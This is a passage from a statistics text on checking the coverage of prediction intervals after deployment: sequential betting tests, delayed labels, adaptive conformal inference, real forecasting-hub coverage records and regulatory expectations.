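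Continuous checking requires only slightly more evidence for an alarm than the earlier one-off test with a 5% risk. After 50 batches, the wealth is 1.9¹² × 0.9³⁸, or about 40, if there have been 12 misses, and 19 if there have been 11. An alarm at that point therefore requires 12 misses, compared with ten for the one-off test.

### How long an alarm takes

The logarithm of the wealth grows by the same average amount with each case, which gives the expected delay. If the true miss rate is 20%, the average growth with λ = 1 is

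0.2 × ln 1.9 + 0.8 × ln 0.9 = 0.044

The wealth has to grow from 1 to 20, and ln 20 is 3.0, so the alarm takes about 3.0/0.044 = 68 cases on average. The true average is a few cases higher because the last miss usually carries the wealth past 20. The standard deviation of the delay is more than 50 cases. A one-off test would need roughly 70 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the same change.

The best bet depends on the true miss rate, which the laboratory doesn't know. The table shows the approximate expected delay for two bets, λ = 1 and a more cautious λ = 0.56.

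| True miss rate | Cases until alarm, λ = 1 | Cases until alarm, λ = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 446 | 245 |
| 20% | 68 | 85 |
| 30% | 25 | 37 |

With λ = 1 and a true miss rate of 12%, the wealth shrinks on average, and the chance of ever getting an alarm is below one in four. So the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that coverage is 90%.

A long period of good coverage also delays the alarm. After 200 cases with a 10% miss rate, the wealth is typically about 0.002, and if the miss rate then rises to 20%, the alarm takes about 207 cases instead of 68. The laboratory can avoid this by resetting the wealth to 1 every quarter, but it then accepts a false-alarm risk of up to 5% per quarter, or 20% per year. Raising the alarm level to 80 brings the yearly risk back to 5% but lengthens the expected delay after a reset to about 99 cases.

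Nearly half of all split conformal rules fall slightly short of their nominal coverage, so a sensitive monitor with α set to exactly 10% could eventually raise an alarm about a harmless shortfall. Valentin recommends stating a tolerance, typically between one and five percentage points. If the laboratory tolerates a miss rate of 12%, it uses α = 0.12, and with λ = 1 the expected delay at a true miss rate of 20% rises from 68 to about 125 cases.

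Valentin tested a monitor of this kind on a simulated robot that estimates its own position. The robot used a particle filter, which represents possible positions as a cloud of points, instead of a neural network. The filter ignored a slow sideways drift, so its 90% intervals could be too narrow. With half the normal drift, none of 20 runs raised an alarm within 500 steps. With normal drift, three of 20 did, at a median of about 330 steps. With double drift, nine of 20 did, at a median of about 143 steps.

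Clustered misses can push the false alarm rate above 5%, because the bound requires each case's chance of a miss, given all earlier cases, to be at most α. Suppose each plant's five batches are either all hits or all misses, and 10% of plants have all misses. The first plant then has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, since 1.9⁵ is 24.8. If the plants are independent of one another, the laboratory can restore the bound by betting once per plant, with m as the fraction of that plant's batches that were misses.

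### Late, missing and selective labels

Laboratories commonly crush concrete samples 28 days after pouring, a delay that no statistical method can shorten. If a plant that pours ten batches a day changes its cement, it will have poured 280 batches before the first result for the new cement arrives. The coverage check then needs about 68 more results, or another week, to raise an alarm.

Late labels don't increase the risk of a false alarm if the lateness is unrelated to the outcomes. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves this for independent misses, provided the tester processes the labels in the order they arrive and fixes each bet before the next group of labels comes in. But suppose weak samples are reported the next day and normal ones after 28 days. If the weak samples are also the misses, the first five results will all be misses, and the alarm will sound even if coverage is perfect.

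Some labels never arrive. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes how a system may be able to track only a limited number of predictions at once, so it loses the feedback on the rest. If the reason for a missing label might depend on the outcome, the tester can count every missing label as a hit. This keeps the false-alarm risk below 5% whatever the reason, but it delays the alarm. If a fifth of all labels are missing at random, a miss rate of 20% looks like 16%, and the expected delay rises from 68 to about 211 cases. To show that coverage is high enough, the tester has to count missing labels as misses instead.

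Acceptance rules cause the most serious gap, because the laboratory normally crushes samples only from the batches it defers. If it also tests a random 5% of accepted batches, the betting test works as before on those, but collecting 68 results now takes about 1,360 accepted batches. The laboratory may prefer to audit, say, half of the batches with strange recipes and 5% of the rest. To estimate overall coverage, it must then weight each audited strange batch by 2 and each audited ordinary batch by 20.

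*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies an extreme version of this problem, in which a classifier either issues a set of labels or requests the true label, but never both. One example is a safety monitor for a language model that takes little compute and either classifies an input itself or passes it to a person or a stronger model. The paper's algorithm requests the true label at random in a fraction T^(−1/3) of T cases, which is 10% of 1,000 cases and 1% of a million. It uses these labels to work out how every possible threshold would have performed.

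The guarantee holds for any sequence of cases chosen in advance, but it is useful only over many cases. With 100 candidate thresholds, their bound allows expected coverage to fall up to about five percentage points below the target over a million cases, and up to about 53 points below it over 1,000, which is practically no guarantee. They also prove that choosing cleverly which cases to ask about can't improve the worst case, although it may help when the data have a pattern.

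### Adaptive conformal inference

A laboratory can also use new outcomes to correct the intervals as it goes. The best-known method is adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. It replaces the fixed miss rate α with a level αₜ that changes after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if interval t missed and 0 if it did not, and γ is a step size. The next interval is a conformal interval with nominal level 1 − αₜ₊₁. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises αₜ by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

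ACI's long-run miss rate approaches α for any sequence of data, and the proof is short. If αₜ falls below 0, the interval becomes infinite, so the next case must be a hit and the level rises again. If αₜ exceeds 1, the interval is empty, so the next case must be a miss and the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T cases gives

αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ × (Tα − number of misses), with t = T

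The left side can't be large, so the number of misses can't be far from Tα. More precisely,

|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT)

With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T, which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 points after 10,000, so the guarantee is of little use for a short series. Raising the step size γ to 0.05 reduces the bound to 1.9 points after 1,000 cases, but every miss then lowers the level by 0.045, almost half its starting value, so the intervals jump in width.

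Gibbs and Candès tested ACI, with γ = 0.005, on the daily price swings of 12 stocks. They used a standard statistical model of volatility, not a neural network, and measured coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days. They show results for four of the stocks, chosen because ordinary conformal intervals clearly failed on them. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, for example, the coverage of ordinary intervals fell during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage on the four stocks stayed within the range that independent misses at a rate of 10% would produce.

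### ACI with late outcomes

ACI normally learns each outcome before it makes the next prediction. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse forecasts whose outcomes arrive τ steps later, with the update

αₜ₊τ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

With τ = 5, the method adjusts the interval for case 6 using the outcome of case 1, the interval for case 7 using the outcome of case 2, and so on. This is equivalent to running five separate, interleaved ACI sequences, each with its own bound. Combining these bounds makes the overall bound τ times as large. For daily forecasts with a delay of 28 days, the bound after 10,000 forecasts is about 51 percentage points instead of 1.8.

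Updating a single level as each outcome arrives has a better worst case. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) shows, for a related method, that a delay of up to D rounds multiplies only the terms in the bound that contain the step size. With a step size of γ = 0.005 and a delay of 28 rounds, this adds almost nothing to the bound.

Intervals can be poor for a time even when a method has a good bound on the average. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) notes that delayed labels can make methods that adjust interval width overshoot, because they issue several predictions before the effect of an update is visible. After a sudden change, late labels keep revealing earlier misses even when the intervals are already wide enough, so the method continues to widen them.

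A delay matters more when conditions change quickly. El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay with the time over which past errors remain informative. A ten-step delay is long if that information fades within a few steps, but short if it lasts for hundreds. In their simulations, the ratio of the two explained performance well when each error resembled the previous one, but less well when calm and volatile periods alternated.

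### What a long-run average can hide

Intervals that cover 98% of outcomes for ten months and 50% for the other two have 90% coverage over the year. ACI can produce such a record because its guarantee allows high coverage in some periods to offset low coverage in others. Starting at a level of 0.1 with γ = 0.005, ACI can miss 23 times in a row before its interval becomes infinite and must contain the next outcome. Ordinary conformal intervals, used without ACI, also had coverage far below 90% for a long stretch on the Australian electricity data of Barber and colleagues.

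Useless intervals can satisfy the long-run guarantee, just as they can have correct average coverage over inputs. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a method that ignores the data and gives intervals of the maximum width for the first 90% of cases and zero width for the rest. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) describes a method that repeats a fixed cycle of infinite and empty intervals, so for a 90% target the coverage score is exactly 0.90 after every ten cases. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) concludes that correct long-run coverage ensures neither reliable coverage at any particular time nor informative intervals.

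*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a successor to ACI that adapts to changes in how fast conditions shift. Under a smoothness assumption, the method also has bounds on its coverage over shorter periods.

Keeping the long-run average coverage very close to 90% can make intervals worse. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) studies the case where conditions are stable. The coverage score of perfect 90% intervals would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.3/√T after T cases, or 0.3 percentage points after 10,000 cases. A method that must keep the score within 0.1 percentage points of 90% has to cancel this variation, so it makes correct intervals too wide after a run of misses and too narrow after a run of hits.

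Gui and colleagues prove how strict a long-run guarantee can be before it makes coverage less accurate on stable data. Suppose a method must keep its average coverage within a constant times T^(−b) of the target for every possible sequence. If b is at most ½, the method can do as well on stable data as ordinary split conformal prediction, apart from a constant factor. If b is larger, its coverage at individual times must be further from the target. ACI with a constant step size has b = 1, the strictest case, so its coverage keeps fluctuating however long conditions remain stable. Shrinking the steps over time reduces the fluctuations but loosens the long-run guarantee. Gui and colleagues instead propose using split conformal prediction and overriding it only when the running count of misses is about to break the limit.

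Someone who monitors a model can learn little about the network from ACI's coverage score. The score ends up near 90% even if the network's predictions have become useless, because ACI widens the intervals until they cover about 90% of outcomes. The level αₜ, the interval width and the interval score are better warning signs. If αₜ settles at 0.01, the intervals now need a nominal level of 99% to cover 90% of outcomes.

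### Coverage records from real use

Public forecasting projects provide some of the best records of intervals in use, because they collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. Since the 2022–23 season, Lemaitre and Lessler have entered a neural network called Influpaint in FluSight, a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) challenge in which teams forecast influenza hospital admissions every week. Influpaint treats a season as an image, with weeks along one side and states along the other, and uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to fill in the coming weeks. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (Lemaitre and Lessler, 2026) reports its coverage.

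In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) evaluated 28 models that sent weekly forecasts of deaths to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The table combines the two records. Both hubs also publish an ensemble forecast, which combines the submitted models and is not itself a neural network.

| Forecast and period | Model | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of wider intervals |
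|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza admissions, 2023–24 | Influpaint (neural network) | 29% | 72% (nominal 90%) |
| Influenza admissions, 2023–24 | FluSight ensemble | 50% | 86% (nominal 90%) |
| Influenza admissions, 2024–25 | Influpaint (neural network) | 15% | 53% (nominal 90%) |
| Influenza admissions, 2024–25 | FluSight ensemble | 50% | 76% (nominal 90%) |
| COVID-19 deaths, April 2020 to October 2021 | GT-DeepCOVID (neural network) | 41% | 84% (nominal 95%) |
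| COVID-19 deaths, same period | DeepGLEAM (epidemic simulation with a neural network) | 70% | 91% (nominal 95%) |
| COVID-19 deaths, same period | Forecast Hub ensemble | 53% | 90% (nominal 95%) |

Chance can't explain Influpaint's 53% coverage. States share the same epidemic, so their hits and misses are far from independent. But even if the whole season counted as only 25 independent cases, the standard deviation of the coverage score would be six percentage points, and the shortfall is 37 points.

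In that same season, Influpaint ranked first of 36 models on the weighted interval score, which combines interval scores at several levels. It ranked eleventh on a version of the score that compares each model with a simple baseline. Influpaint also had the smallest average error, but its intervals missed the outcome almost half of the time.

Lemaitre and Lessler also ran the final version of Influpaint on both past seasons, and its 90% intervals covered 85% of outcomes in each. Part of the improvement may come from a better model, but the rerun also used the final admission figures for the weeks before each forecast, while the live model had only the first reports, which hospitals later revised. They also compared design choices on the same two seasons, which may have raised the rerun's coverage. An agency that saw only the rerun would have expected much better coverage than the live forecasts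 had.

The 95% intervals of all 28 models in the COVID-19 comparison covered less than 95% of outcomes, and the lowest coverage was 31%. Checking coverage at only one level can be misleading. DeepGLEAM's 95% intervals covered slightly too few outcomes, but its 50% intervals covered 70%, so they were much too wide.

The Forecast Hub ensemble had 90% coverage over 18 months, but less than 80% during some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida. In Louisiana and Michigan, its 95% intervals covered at least 95% of outcomes during a wave, but they were very wide. Coverage was least reliable when hospitals most needed to plan, because the models generally predicted too few deaths while numbers were rising and too many while they were falling.

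According to *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, the 90% intervals of an operational ensemble often had close to 90% coverage across diseases and regions. Coverage for influenza was usually above 90%, but it dropped in mid-November, when admissions rose earlier than expected.

When a model is in use, it can be unclear whether an interval covered the outcome. Health agencies revise their figures, so an interval may miss the first reported number but cover the final one. Cramer and colleagues also point out that forecasts can influence decisions and change the outcome. If a forecast of many deaths leads people to stay at home, fewer may die, and the death count may fall below the interval.

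### What regulators and guidelines ask for

Regulators generally ask for more than a score from one test set, and much of what they want concerns the period after release. In medicine, Kladny and colleagues report that authorities in the United States and Europe rely on standards and policy guidance that stress continuous monitoring and transparency, particularly for models that change after release. They also cite FUTURE-AI, an international consensus guideline for AI in healthcare, which includes calibrated uncertainty outputs in its traceability requirements. This is closer to prediction intervals than most official texts come, but the guideline isn't law, and calibrated outputs are one of its many recommendations.

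In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, recommending that manufacturers report performance for relevant patient groups and plan how to monitor the device in use. A coverage score averaged over all patients would not meet the first recommendation, and a score computed before release could not replace monitoring.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and must collect and analyse performance data after the system goes on the market. The Act doesn't prescribe a metric or a minimum value. A provider could therefore report the coverage of its intervals, but would still have to justify why that metric and that level suit the system's purpose,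 and keep checking both.

In 2024, the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) published a second version of its guidance on machine learning. The agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which a system may operate and to monitor whether the system stays within them. The coverage results under changed conditions support this approach.

Banking supervisors come closest to accepting a count of hits and misses as evidence. The 250 observations in the Basel scheme described earlier come from a risk model's actual use, not from a test set its developer put aside. Even so, a count in the amber zone is not enough on its own to judge the model.
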